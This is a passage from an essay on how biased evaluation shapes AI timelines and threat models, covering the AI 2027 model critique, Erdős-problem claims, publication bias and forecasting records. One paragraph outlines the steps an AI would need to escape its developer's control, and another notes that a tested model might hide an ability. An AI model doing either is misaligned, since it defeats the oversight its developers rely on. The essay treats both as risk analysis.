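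Two hobbyists, Kevin Barreto and Liam Price, soon made the same mistake. On Christmas morning, Barreto announced that they had used AI to solve another of the problems, but within hours he learned that Erdős had solved it himself in 1977. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* reports that by January 4, 2026, they had used GPT-5.2 Pro to solve a different one, and nobody could find an earlier solution.

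On May 20, OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its models had disproved Erdős's conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Mathematicians had worked on the problem for nearly 80 years, and most had believed the conjecture. The mathematician Tim Gowers wrote that he would have recommended the proof to a leading journal without hesitation. In August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented solutions to more of Erdős's problems.

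Bloom changed his assessment as the evidence changed. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, a paper introducing a new test for AI, Adamczewski and Bloom describe the solutions to three famous problems, including the one about unit distances, as "a watershed moment". They also explain that a list of successes can mislead because companies usually announce only the problems their models solve, so readers can't work out the success rate.

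Known success rates vary widely. Google DeepMind researchers tried 700 problems that Bloom had marked open and reported four new solutions and nine forgotten old ones. A later DeepMind system solved 9 of 353. For their own test, Adamczewski and Bloom chose 68 especially interesting and difficult unsolved problems and allowed each model $300 per problem. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 3% of them, and four other models solved none.

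OpenAI's October 2026 release was much larger. Leech and colleagues report that it contained 722 papers on 372 problems, out of about 4,000 the model tried. OpenAI described 63% of the 372 as fully solved. It withdrew three proofs and repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research mathematics. These rates aren't directly comparable because the problems and budgets differed.

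The October 2025 announcement was false, but AI models began solving open problems within months. Enthusiasts who expected this were right, although the announcement gave them no good reason to expect it.

### The AI 2027 timeline model

The scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, came with a statistical model of when AI would become a "superhuman coder", able to do an AI researcher's job 30 times as fast as a person and at one-thirtieth of the cost. Its authors wrote that almost a million people visited their website within weeks, and that hundreds had reviewed the text. In June, *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (titotal, 2025) examined the code and argued that the model's basic structure was unsound. titotal, a computational physicist, had planned to ignore the scenario and wait for it to fail, but changed plans as it kept spreading.

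One of the model's two methods used time horizons. An AI system has a time horizon of one hour if it succeeds 80% of the time at tasks that take a person an hour. The authors started from a horizon of 15 minutes, which they expected to double in 4.5 months. They gave about a 40% probability to a curve on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The doublings then take 4.5 months, 4.05 months, 3.645 months and so on, which adds up to

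4.5 + 4.05 + 3.645 + … = 4.5 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 45 months

The curve therefore fits infinitely many doublings into less than four years, wherever it starts. On these figures, AI would take about 37 months to progress from 15-minute tasks to tasks that would take a person ten working years. Starting from 15-nanosecond tasks, which are 60 billion times shorter, it would take about 45 months. A sensible forecast should depend much more on what AI can do today. When a Reddit user ran the actual code with a starting point of 15 nanoseconds, the most likely date for a superhuman coder was still mid-2026, although the median moved to 2035 because the model also included slower curves.

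As titotal acknowledged, the forecasters could defend the curve as a short-term approximation. They also argued that an AI system might need fewer new skills to get from one-week tasks to one-year tasks than from one-hour tasks to one-week tasks. That may be true, but it doesn't explain why each doubling should take exactly 10% less time than the one before. METR's data had only 11 points, and titotal fitted another accelerating curve to them about equally well. Titotal's curve gave a time horizon of a few months in 2030, when the forecasters' type of curve would already have reached infinity.

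The authors preferred their second method, which was supposed to begin with AI scores on a set of research tasks. They described fitting a curve to these scores, but titotal found that the simulation code never used the curve and relied instead on dates that the forecasters had entered by hand. Eli Lifland, one of the authors, said that the curve had informed those dates and agreed to correct the description.

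Lifland also agreed to remove an argument that, according to titotal, pointed toward slower progress instead of faster. He accepted that a graph the team had publicized did not represent the model's results. The authors paid titotal a $500 bounty, while maintaining that superhuman coders by 2027 remained a serious possibility. At first Lifland wrote that the critique would not move their overall median forecast significantly, but he later added that it plausibly would. (A revised model had already moved his own median under the preferred method to 2030, but he had made that change before the critique appeared.)

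The critique had mistakes too. Its author accused the AI 2027 team of leaving a number out of its description, then found the number in a table and apologized for calling the supposed omission a falsehood.

The critique scored 286 karma on the EA Forum, so readers there didn't punish it. *The practical value of flawed models* praised it on the same forum. That post's writer had already experimented with the code and distrusted the accelerating curve enough to set its probability to about zero, but had missed many of the other problems.

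Some responses on LessWrong were more defensive. *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* thanked titotal for the substance, but complained that the critique sometimes demanded too close a match with past data and that its title called the model "bad". In the comments on that post, someone who had worked on AI 2027 compared the critique unfavorably with the scenario's own presentation. The complaint about past data matters because no simple curve will fit every point, but the one about the title has no bearing on whether the code used the fitted curve.

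The two sides still disagreed about whether a flawed model is better than none. Lifland thought their model was, unfortunately, still the best available and challenged others to improve on it. The critique offered no replacement and argued that people should instead make plans that would work under many futures. Publishing the code helped, since it let an outsider find the errors. But with so few data points, the model's results depended heavily on its authors' judgment, and readers could easily have mistaken that judgment for a measurement.

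The group behind the original forecast has since developed a new model, the AI Futures Model, and METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) mentions a simplified version by a METR researcher. Nobody can yet score the original forecast of superhuman coders in 2027. If they do arrive that year, the date will have been right, but that won't justify a curve that gives nearly the same date from almost any starting point.

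### Who found the flaws, and who admitted them

| Claim | Who found the main flaws | What its authors gave up | What they kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple's puzzles | Lawsen and other critics | The impossible puzzles and the largest Hanoi puzzles | The claim that reasoning collapses on hard puzzles |
| METR's slowdown | METR, in its follow-up | The slowdown as a description of current tools | The result for early 2025 |
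| GPT-5 and Erdős | Bloom, who ran the website | The claim that GPT-5 had solved the problems | The value of its literature search |
| AI 2027's model | titotal, a skeptic | One argument, a graph and part of the description | The claim that 2027 was a serious possibility |

Opponents found the main flaws in two of the four cases. This fits the experiments in which people looked harder for errors in unwelcome arguments. Another, simpler explanation is that authors and friendly reviewers usually fix the errors they notice before anyone else sees the work, so outsiders will find most of what remains. Bloom had a different advantage, because he knew exactly what "open" meant on his own website.

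The people behind each claim admitted mistakes. OpenAI's staff had little choice, since anyone could read the papers that GPT-5 had found. Shojaee and colleagues conceded details but kept their main conclusions, as did AI 2027. That can be reasonable if enough of the evidence survives, as the evidence from the 11-move River Crossing puzzle did. It is more worrying when someone loses the main support for a conclusion and immediately finds another, as Lawsen did by first arguing that models ran out of space and then that they chose to stop early. The new explanation could still be right, but it needed its own test.

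Four chosen cases can't show how often any of this happens. Suppose 200 papers about AI capabilities each contain one serious flaw. Opponents find 20 of the flaws, supporters find 5, and nobody finds the other 175. Opponents would have found 80% of the flaws in a collection of the resulting disputes, which would omit the 175 papers whose flaws everyone missed. The four cases here are also famous because people argued about them. They were chosen to split evenly between capability claims and limit claims, so the split doesn't show which kind is more often wrong.

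Hindsight makes it even harder to compare the two sides. Because AI improved quickly after 2025, people who doubted claims about its limits now look wise, including any who had bad reasons. The skeptics would look wise on the same arguments if progress had stalled. A fairer study would choose papers at random before anyone had objected to them, record what each reader believed about AI capabilities, and pay enthusiasts and skeptics equally to look for errors in all of them.

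## How could biased judgment distort timelines and threat models?

Biased judgment on a forum affects which arguments readers see, so it can mislead even a reader who reasons perfectly about each one. Even a mild bias can cause a large error, which can then affect timelines (forecasts of when AI will reach a stated level of ability) and threat models (descriptions of how AI could cause a given harm and which abilities that would take). Nobody has measured how strongly any AI safety forum filters arguments, so the size of the effect there is unknown. Forecasting records show which way people have been wrong about AI, but rarely why.

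### A forum that hides six arguments out of twenty

Suppose there are twenty independent arguments, ten that AI progress will be fast and ten that it will soon run into limits. Each should double the odds of the side it supports. A reader who starts at 50% on fast progress and considers all twenty should finish at 50%, because the arguments cancel out.

Now suppose that voters on a forum are somewhat kinder to arguments for fast progress. They bring 80% of those arguments to readers' attention, but only 60% of the arguments for limits. The reader sees eight of one kind and six of the other:

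odds of fast progress = 2^8 ÷ 2^6 = 4, which is a probability of 80%

The reader has weighed all fourteen arguments correctly. The mistake is to assume that there are no others.

A reader who knows the two percentages can correct for them. If eight arguments for fast progress got through at a rate of 80%, there were probably ten to begin with. Six arguments for limits at a rate of 60% also suggest ten. Two arguments for fast progress and four for limits are therefore missing, and accounting for them divides the odds by four, which brings the reader back to 50%. The reader only needs to know roughly how many arguments are missing and how strong they are, not what they are.

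But readers who suspect bias also need to know roughly how large it is, because overestimating it can leave them further from the truth than the forum's most trusting readers. If they think the forum shows only 50% of the arguments for limits, they will infer that twelve exist and finish at 20%, which is as far from the right answer as 80%. If they think it shows 40%, they will infer fifteen and finish at 3%.

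A forum with the opposite filter, which shows 60% of the arguments for fast progress and 80% of those for limits, would leave the same reader with a 20% probability of fast progress. Two people could start with the same beliefs, read only sound arguments and finish 60 percentage points apart. Suppose fast progress means AGI in 2029 and slow progress means 2045. The average estimate would be 2032 for the first forum's reader, 2042 for the second's, and 2037 for someone who had read everything.

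Reading more arguments doesn't help if the forum filters them the same way. With twenty arguments on each side instead of ten, the first forum would show sixteen from one side and twelve from the other, and the reader would reach 94%.

### Counting one report several times

Repetition makes the error worse. If three more people on the first forum restate one of the eight arguments for fast progress, and the reader mistakes each post for a new argument, the reader counts eleven arguments to six and reaches 97%.

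Some readers may have made this mistake in November 2026, after METR reported on how quickly Anthropic's models were improving, as measured by a single score that combines many tests. *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news article from 凤凰网, says the score had been rising by about 15 points a year, but from October 2025 it rose at a rate of about 29, or 1.9 times as fast. The 95% confidence interval for that ratio was 1.5 to 2.8, and different assumptions about the difficulty of the test questions gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI itself now accounted for perhaps 80% of the extra speed, but stressed that this was very uncertain. The public version of its report omits the specific evidence that growth in computing power could not explain the change.

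Other people then built on these figures. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, the group behind *AI 2027* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) used them to estimate that AI was making progress happen 1.7 times as fast as it had historically. (If progress is 90% faster than before and AI is responsible for 80% of the increase, AI has made it about 70% faster.) They called METR's report the biggest single reason for their new forecast. In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) described that forecast and new predictions by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano as two prominent reactions to the same report.

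If a reader starts with a 50% probability of fast progress and treats the report and the two reactions as three independent findings that each double the odds, they will reach 89%. If the reactions only repeated METR's evidence, the right answer would be 67%. The right figure is probably in between, because the forecasters also considered other evidence. But Mowshowitz thought many people should have shortened their timelines months earlier, when Anthropic and OpenAI were already describing their internal progress. Some of the November revisions may therefore have been late reactions to old evidence, which readers could easily have mistaken for new evidence.

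### How false claims become accepted facts

Researchers also filter evidence when they decide which results to publish. *Publication bias and the canonization of false facts* (Nissen, Magidson and colleagues, 2016) models what happens when researchers publish positive results more often than negative ones. In the model, researchers test a claim repeatedly, and readers use Bayes' rule to update their beliefs after each published result, unaware that some negative results are missing. Testing stops when readers are confident enough to accept the claim as fact or reject it.

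Suppose the claim is false, but 5% of tests give a positive result anyway. Out of 1,000 tests, 50 will be positive and 950 negative. If researchers publish all the positive results and a tenth of the negative ones, readers will see 50 positive papers and 95 negative papers.

Most of the published papers are right, but readers will grow more confident in the false claim. A positive result is 12 times as likely if the claim is true than if it is false (60% compared with 5%), so each one multiplies readers' odds by 12. A negative result is only about 2.4 times as likely if the claim is false (95% compared with 40%). It takes almost three negative papers to cancel out a positive one, and readers see fewer than two for each positive one. If researchers published a fifth of their negative results, readers would see nearly four, and their confidence would fall. Nissen and colleagues found that with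 these error rates and a strict standard of proof, false claims usually came to be accepted as facts unless negative results were at least 20% as likely to be published as positive ones.

Readers who knew about the filter should multiply their odds by only 2.7 after a positive paper. They should divide their odds by about 10 after a negative one, because a negative result that appears despite the filter is much stronger evidence than it looks.

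A rate below 20% is realistic in at least one field. Nissen and colleagues cite a review of antidepressant trials registered with the US drug regulator. Researchers had published 37 of the 38 positive trials as positive. Of the 24 negative trials, they had published only 3 as negative and presented another 5 as positive.

In the model, demanding more evidence often fails to keep false claims from being accepted. If the average published paper makes readers more confident in a false claim, waiting for more papers only increases that confidence. When 25% of tests of a false claim gave positive results, a stricter standard of evidence led to more false claims being accepted as fact unless researchers published at least about 30% of their negative results.

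It helped much more if negative results became more surprising, and therefore easier to publish, as a claim became widely accepted. Novelty may have helped skeptical posts on LessWrong after *AI 2027* and could work as a similar safeguard, but one year of scores on one forum is weak evidence that it does.

The model fits AI research imperfectly. It has only one kind of positive result, but researchers may welcome both a striking success and a striking failure by a famous AI system. Nissen and colleagues point out that if findings in opposite directions both count as positive, errors will appear on both sides and readers can notice the conflict. The model also treats a claim as permanently true or false, but claims about what AI can't do can go out of date. Researchers may be slow to retest them because journals seldom want papers that merely confirm an accepted fact.

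### Which way have AI forecasts been wrong?

If biased judgment pushed beliefs about AI in one direction, forecasts might have missed in that direction too. The best test comes from a 2022 forecasting tournament, because the organizers chose the questions before anyone knew the answers. The 169 participants were either superforecasters, who have a strong record of predicting world events, or experts on a subject such as AI or nuclear weapons. By 2025, outcomes were known for 38 of the 172 questions, and the organizers scored the forecasts on those questions in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

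Both groups had underestimated AI. The table gives the probability that each group had assigned to what actually happened.

| AI outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
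| Gold-medal result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The same people were too optimistic about climate technology, so general pessimism about technology doesn't explain this. Superforecasters expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air by 2024, and experts expected 0.60 million, but the real figure was 0.01 million. Both groups also expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to be much cheaper than it was.

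More recent forecasts have also, on the whole, underestimated AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reviewed 18 months of predictions. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it less. Company leaders were mostly the only ones who were too optimistic. Developments they predicted within six months typically took six to 18 months. Many readers dismissed Todd's own March 2025 forecast as company hype, but Todd found that it had also underestimated progress.

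Other collections give the opposite impression. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five predictions by September 2026, and four of them had given dates that were too early. These included the prediction that radiologists would be obsolete by 2021 and Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The only correct prediction was that AI would win a gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad, which the superforecasters had thought very unlikely. But by its own description the site collects the loudest public predictions, so it is likely to miss modest ones.

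Experts have long predicted AI advances too early. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026) quotes Herbert Simon, a founder of the field, who wrote in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. In 1970 another founder, Marvin Minsky, expected a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. These examples are evidence that experts can be badly overconfident about AI, but they can't show how often, because the archive leaves out predictions that came true. Its categories (AGI, superintelligence, the singularity, and jobs and society) also mostly concern things that forecasters expect AI to achieve, not the many things that experts have said computers would never do.

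The tournament is therefore better evidence than either collection, and it suggests that informed people have recently expected too little of AI. They may no longer do so, because forecasters who have been surprised several times in one direction may correct their mistake or overcorrect.

### The forecasts of late 2026

The *AI 2027* forecasters have been wrong in both directions. In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress had been only about 65% as fast as the scenario predicted. Lifland and Kokotajlo later raised this to about 75%. By then, Kokotajlo's median date for an AI that could replace a company's programmers had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 (AI Futures Project, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead shortened their timelines slightly and said they felt "somewhat more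 confident" because they had better models and evidence (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026).

Three months later, METR's report surprised them. Even Kokotajlo, whose forecast was the fastest, had given less than a 4% chance that AI would speed up progress as much as the report implied. In their November update, all of them expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. By this they meant AI so good that a company would rather keep it and lose all its human researchers than have the world's best human team without AI. They gave a chance of between 35% and 65% that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

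Lifland and colleagues used several methods to reach this forecast, and most gave dates between February 2027 and mid-2028. Their agreement is weaker support for the forecast than it seems because the methods share some evidence. Two used people's own reports of how much AI had sped up their work. Another extended a graph published by Anthropic, and the one that gave February 2027 kept only simulated futures that matched METR's guess about AI's share. If Anthropic's recent progress turns out to have been unusual, or METR's guess is wrong, several of the methods will be wrong together. The forecasters warned that they had written quickly and might have made mistakes, but doubted that these would change the conclusion.

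All three of the group's forecast updates in 2026 brought its timelines forward. Forecasters who use evidence well shouldn't be able to predict which way they will revise next, because if they could, they should revise immediately. A run of revisions in one direction can therefore be a sign that forecasters are reacting too slowly. But if each revision were equally likely to go either way, all three would go the same way a quarter of the time, so this run is only weak evidence of a slow reaction.

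Other people revised their views at about the same time. *'I was seriously wrong'* (Croxton, 2026) reported on experts who thought superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as 2027. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) now expected superintelligence by 2030, after arguing for a year and a half that models were less productive because they couldn't learn on the job. One of his readers objected that they used AI at work every day and saw no sign of this. Both may have been reporting honestly, since someone who uses AI in an ordinary office sees different things from someone who interviews AI researchers.

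Some experts still expect full automation to take much longer. Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, gives a median date of 2040. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), he and Kokotajlo discuss why they disagree. They differ mainly about a feedback loop in which AI improves AI research, which produces better AI. Kokotajlo thinks there is more than a 50% chance that this loop will soon produce AI far better than any human expert. Erdil gives it 10–20% over the next three years, because he doubts that better software could keep the loop going for long without more computing power and data. They disagree about what causes progress, not about what current models can do. Erdil expects that by next year AI will be able to beat any video game available on Steam and fold laundry at roughly human speed.

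The blogger Dan Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, concedes that enthusiasts have predicted AI's abilities better than many of their critics. Williams also doubts that superintelligence will arrive within a few years and transform the world soon afterward, partly because such extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence. This skepticism is a reasonable prior, and Williams accepts that none of the arguments for it is decisive. A good record of predicting benchmark results is a stronger reason to trust enthusiasts about the next benchmark than about how fast factories, laboratories and governments will change.

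### Accurate forecasts and fair judgment

A forecaster can be right without having judged the evidence fairly. Suppose a reader in 2022 upvoted every argument for fast progress without reading it and ignored every argument for limits. By 2025, the reader's beliefs about the four AI outcomes in the tournament would have looked more accurate than those of most superforecasters.

Being wrong doesn't prove bias either. People who correctly give a 2.3% chance to each of 100 unrelated events should expect two or three of them to happen. The four AI questions were related. Someone who underestimated the general pace of AI research would probably get them all wrong, so they are closer to one large surprise than to four separate ones.

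The superforecasters may also have followed a habit of expecting little change. The Forecasting Research Institute found that, across all 38 questions, individual forecasters did no better than a rule that predicted no change. Many of the dramatic events in the questions didn't happen, so expecting little change was usually sensible, but not on AI. A person could apply this habit impartially to evidence on every subject and still be badly wrong about AI.

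A single outcome is weak evidence of whose forecast was better. Suppose Kokotajlo gives a 50% chance that AI better than any human expert will arrive before 2029, and Erdil gives it 20%. The result would favor Kokotajlo's view by 2.5 to 1 if such AI arrives by then, and Erdil's by 1.6 to 1 if it doesn't. Either result should move a neutral observer only modestly, and neither would show how Kokotajlo or Erdil judges a paper whose conclusion they dislike.

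Short-term forecasting accuracy is also weak evidence of who is right about catastrophe. In the tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between people's accuracy on the 38 questions and their estimates of the risk of human extinction or other disasters by 2100. Enthusiasts can fairly cite AI's record on mathematics as evidence about its abilities, but they can't use it in the same way to argue that AI will be dangerous.

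### What disagreements about AI risk depend on

*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026), first released in December 2025, suggests that different values are usually not the main reason people disagree about AI's dangers. If they were, biased beliefs about capabilities would matter less. The study covered 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast, on which many AI researchers and executives have appeared. Language models extracted each guest's conclusions about AI risk and the premises behind them, including unstated ones. Two people checked the results for a sample of thirty speakers.

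The models then paired optimistic arguments about existential risk with pessimistic ones and identified where each pair diverged. They separated root disagreements from those that would disappear once the speakers settled a more basic one. For example, the AI researcher Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy both regard human extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up and whether people could recover from a failure.

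| Type of premise | Share of root disagreements | Expected share |
|---|---|---|
| Causal (what leads to what) | 40.1% | 28.6% |
| Forecast | 25.7% | 10.7% |
| Present fact | 19.0% | 38.6% |
| Value | 11.1% | 16.6% |

The expected share is how often each type of premise would have caused disagreement if speakers had disagreed equally about all their premises. Causal beliefs and forecasts together account for almost two-thirds of the root disagreements. Speakers often mentioned present facts but seldom disagreed about them. In the debate about jobs, forecasts alone were the root of nearly half the disagreements. Values and definitions seemed to matter more in the debate about whether AI companions can replace human relationships, but there were too few arguments to be sure.

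Forecasts and causal beliefs are also the premises a biased forum could most easily distort, because readers can check today whether a model passes a test but have to rely on arguments about what the next model will do. However, some forecasts in the study were about how governments or attackers would behave, not about capabilities, and two people with the same timeline could disagree about those.

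The study covers guests on one podcast, who don't represent all experts, and people may give reasons in an interview that aren't the ones that persuaded them. Speakers may also prefer to argue about predictions because attacking someone's values seems rude. Koçak and colleagues reply that their method recovers many unstated values. They add that a separate project, in which opposing experts worked together for months, also traced the disagreement to causal beliefs and forecasts. That project did little to bring the two sides closer to agreement.

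### Which dangers would people overlook or fund too early?

A threat model often requires an AI system to do several things in a row, so a small bias about each step can greatly change the overall probability. To escape its developer's control, for instance, a system might need to find a security flaw, copy itself to other computers, pay for them and avoid detection. If each step has an independent 50% chance of being within its abilities, the chance that it can do all four is about 6%. A reader of a forum that overstates AI's limits might give each step 25% and get 0.4%, while a reader of a forum that overstates its abilities might give each step 80% and get 41%.

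These figures treat the steps as independent, but a model that can find security flaws is probably also better than average at avoiding detection. Accounting for this would raise the total and make it less sensitive to bias about any single step, though the two readers' totals would still be far apart.

People who overstate AI's limits will mostly dismiss dangers that require strong abilities, such as AI that carries out cyberattacks by itself, helps design weapons or resists human control. In 2022, someone who trusted the superforecasters had little reason to prepare for AI that could do gold-medal mathematics by 2025, or for any danger that depended on that ability. Bowman had already warned that underclaiming could leave people unprepared for harm from more capable systems.

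People who overestimate AI capabilities are more likely to fund the wrong safety work, or to fund it too soon. A donor who believed Minsky in 1970 might have spent a decade's budget on making hand-written logical programs safe, and little of that work would apply to a modern language model. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, argues that safety work on today's methods is more likely to be useful if advanced AI arrives soon, because it will then probably use similar methods. A donor who is unsure when advanced AI will arrive might prefer research that would be useful whatever methods it uses.

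Money spent early on distant dangers also isn't available for present ones. A hospital that overestimates a language model may let it make decisions it can't make reliably, which could hurt patients. Dangers like this, which come from a system's weakness, fit the view in *AI as Normal Technology*, by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (Knight First Amendment Institute). It compares AI to electricity and the internet, and objects to treating it as a separate species that might become superintelligent. The economics blogger Noah Smith (2026) complains in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* that almost every discussion of AI safety in San Francisco is about whether AI will rapidly improve itself. If he is right, people there may be neglecting dangers that don't depend on the answer.

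A distorted timeline can also make the same technology seem more or less dangerous. McAleese guessed that a superintelligent AI built in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each year of safety research would lower this by about one percentage point. On those figures, the risk would be 45% if superintelligence arrived in 2027 and 32% if it arrived in 2040. If a biased forum persuaded a reader to expect the earlier date instead of the later one, the reader would raise their estimate by 13 points without learning anything new about how AI might cause harm.

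Timelines also affect policy. Lifland and colleagues expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, so they want companies to pause or greatly slow the development of the most advanced AI. If they are wrong about the date, people may take their next warning less seriously, but if they are right and governments have planned for 2040, there will be little time to act. A biased timeline doesn't always change what someone should do, however. Mowshowitz, who puts the probability of such a researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, recommends having a plan that works either way. Erdil and Kokotajlo agree that society needs a plan, even though Erdil gives rapid self-improvement at most a 20% chance and Kokotajlo gives it more than 50%.

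### Why a failed test is weaker evidence than a success

When researchers test whether a model has a dangerous ability, they usually learn more from a success than from a failure. Breaking into a test network shows that a model can break into at least one network. A model that fails might lack the ability, but it might also have hidden it, or the researchers might have given it poor instructions, too little time or the wrong tools. GPT-3 at first looked so much weaker than Delphi at moral questions partly because of poor instructions.

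Suppose a model that has an ability shows it in 60% of tests, and a model that lacks it seems to show it in 2%, by luck or because of a flaw in the test. A success is then 30 times as likely if the model has the ability, while a failure is only about 2.5 times as likely if the model lacks it (98% compared with 40%). Someone who starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that the model has the ability should go up to 97% after a success but only down to 29% after a failure.

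It would take almost four independent failures to count as much as one success, and repeated failures usually aren't independent. If a researcher tests a model for an ability a hundred times with the same bad instructions, the hundredth failure adds very little evidence. If several teams each try hard to bring out the ability and fail, that is much better evidence that the model lacks it. A claim that a model lacks an ability therefore needs more testing than a claim that it has one, and reviewers who ask for more testing aren't necessarily biased against claims about limits.

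A success is weaker evidence if models without the ability can also pass the test. If such a model would pass 30% of the time because the answers had leaked into its training data, a success would only double the odds that the model has the ability.

One success doesn't show that an AI agent can reliably run a factory for a year, while a few serious failures may show that it can't. Attackers often don't need reliability. If a model succeeds in 5% of its attempts to break into a network and its user can try 60 times, it has about a 95% chance of getting in at least once. But a company that relies on AI to stop such attacks needs it to work almost every time. A model with a 5% success rate could therefore be a serious threat but useless as a defense, so people who overestimate AI's abilities may underestimate a danger because they trust AI to protect them from it.

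## What reduces the influence of prior beliefs on evaluation?

The best-supported remedy is to have reviewers judge a study before they know its result, so that they can't mark it down for a result they disagree with. Other remedies include hiding earlier votes, rewarding accurate forecasts and getting opponents to work together. Most of the evidence comes from psychology and political science. No published experiment appears to have tested whether any of these remedies makes AI researchers or forum users fairer to claims they doubt.

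### Judging a study before its results are known

In results-blind review, reviewers judge a study's question and method without seeing its results. Authors may remove the results from a finished paper or submit a plan before starting the study. For a registered report, reviewers approve the plan, and the journal promises to publish the study whatever it finds. Chambers and Tzavella (2022) explain in *The past, present and future of Registered Reports* that reviewers later check the finished paper against the plan but can't reopen the debate about the method.

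Registered reports are much more likely than ordinary papers to report results that don't support their hypotheses. *An Excess of Positive Results* examined the first hypothesis in each of 71 registered reports and 152 ordinary papers in psychology. The results supported that hypothesis in 44% of the registered reports, compared with 96% of the ordinary papers.

Suppose researchers who write ordinary papers also get positive results 44% of the time, so that 100 studies produce 44 positive results and 56 negative ones. If journals published all 44 positive results, they could publish only about two of the negative ones for 96% of published results to be positive. That is about 3% of negative results, far below the 20% needed in Nissen and colleagues' model to stop false claims from becoming accepted facts. The real share is probably higher, because researchers may choose registered reports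 for riskier ideas, which are less likely to produce positive results.

The gap is also smaller in two other comparisons that *Preregistration in practice* describes (64% against 79%, and 48% against 66%). These comparisons grouped registered reports with preregistered studies, which had a plan recorded in advance but often no promise of publication.

The extra failures don't seem to come from worse research. *Questionable Research Practices, Low Statistical Power, and Other Obstacles to Replicability* describes an experiment in which 353 researchers compared 29 registered reports with 57 ordinary papers on similar topics. They rated the registered reports as more rigorous and better overall, and no less creative.

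Hiding results doesn't remove every preference for positive ones. *Can Results-Free Review Reduce Publication Bias?* (Findley, Jensen and colleagues, 2016) describes a trial at a political science journal, which received 19 submissions, sent 10 to reviewers and accepted three. The editors' impression was that reviewers paid more attention than usual to whether the theory made sense and whether the method could test it, but they had no comparison group. Reviewers were still reluctant to approve studies that might find nothing, because they couldn't tell whether a null result would mean that the theory was wrong or that the test was too weak. Some reviewers admitted their own biases.

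Machine learning has tried reviewing studies without their results on a small scale. At NeurIPS's *The pre-registration workshop*, which followed a 2020 pilot, authors submitted an experimental plan, and reviewers judged the plan and the argument for it. *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning* (2024) urges journals and conferences to accept registered reports, but concedes most such reforms would give researchers more work and more negative results to report. Another paper titled *Position*, which defends negative results, suggests splitting conference review into two phases to suit the field's fast pace.

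Someone also has to enforce a preregistered plan. *Pre-registered tests of solid-state-physics-inspired LLM compression* (2026) reports that its researchers wrote a script to gate their preregistered experiments, then found no evidence that it had ever run.

Results-blind review would suit a test of whether an AI agent can run a factory, but many forum posts have no experimental results to hide. If a post argues that current methods can't produce AGI, removing the conclusion would remove most of the post. Even without seeing results, reviewers can reject a study plan because they think the question is silly.

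### Hidden scores and separate votes

A forum could hide a post's score from each reader until they vote or choose not to. This should make votes more independent by reducing the herding that visible votes can cause. Reviewers can follow each other too. *Testing for Reviewer Anchoring in Peer Review* (Liu, Jecmen and colleagues, 2023) cites an experiment in which 47% of reviewers changed their scores after seeing scores from fictitious colleagues. But it also cites a randomized trial at ICML that found no herding in reviewers' discussions.

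If a forum hides karma scores but still ranks posts by karma, readers can see which post is at the top. During a post's first day, the forum could show it in random order with other new posts and count only votes from people who hadn't seen its score. This would make it somewhat harder for readers to decide what to read, and members of a forum of AI enthusiasts could still independently vote down every claim that AI's capabilities are limited.

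Agreement votes are meant to let readers express disagreement without lowering a comment's karma, but the link between karma and agreement on EA Forum comments doesn't show whether they work. A forum could test this by hiding the agreement buttons from a random half of readers. If the buttons work, readers who have them should be less likely to give karma downvotes to comments they disagree with. Even then, a reader who thinks every argument against their view is weak will downvote those arguments on both karma and agreement.

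### Bets and scored forecasts

Forecasting scores can make it costly to exaggerate. Under the Brier score, a forecaster who gives an event probability q gets a penalty of (1 − q)² if it happens and q² if it doesn't. If the forecaster really believes that the probability is p, the expected penalty is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

Under the Brier score, forecasters minimize their expected penalty by stating the probability they actually believe. Someone who privately gives AGI by 2030 a 30% chance, but says 70% to please a forum, raises their expected penalty from 0.21 to 0.37.

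Scores and bets also make mistakes harder to forget. Matthew Barnett, for example, conceded his bet against short timelines early, and the 2022 tournament showed how badly superforecasters had underestimated AI. But neither case shows that forecasters became fairer judges of other people's arguments, since someone can learn to give better probabilities and still dismiss any paper they disagree with as badly designed.

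Many important claims also take too long to settle or never get a clear answer, and a person who bets correctly on human extinction can't collect the winnings. Scored forecasts therefore work best for narrow claims, such as whether a model will pass a particular test by June.

### Bringing opponents together

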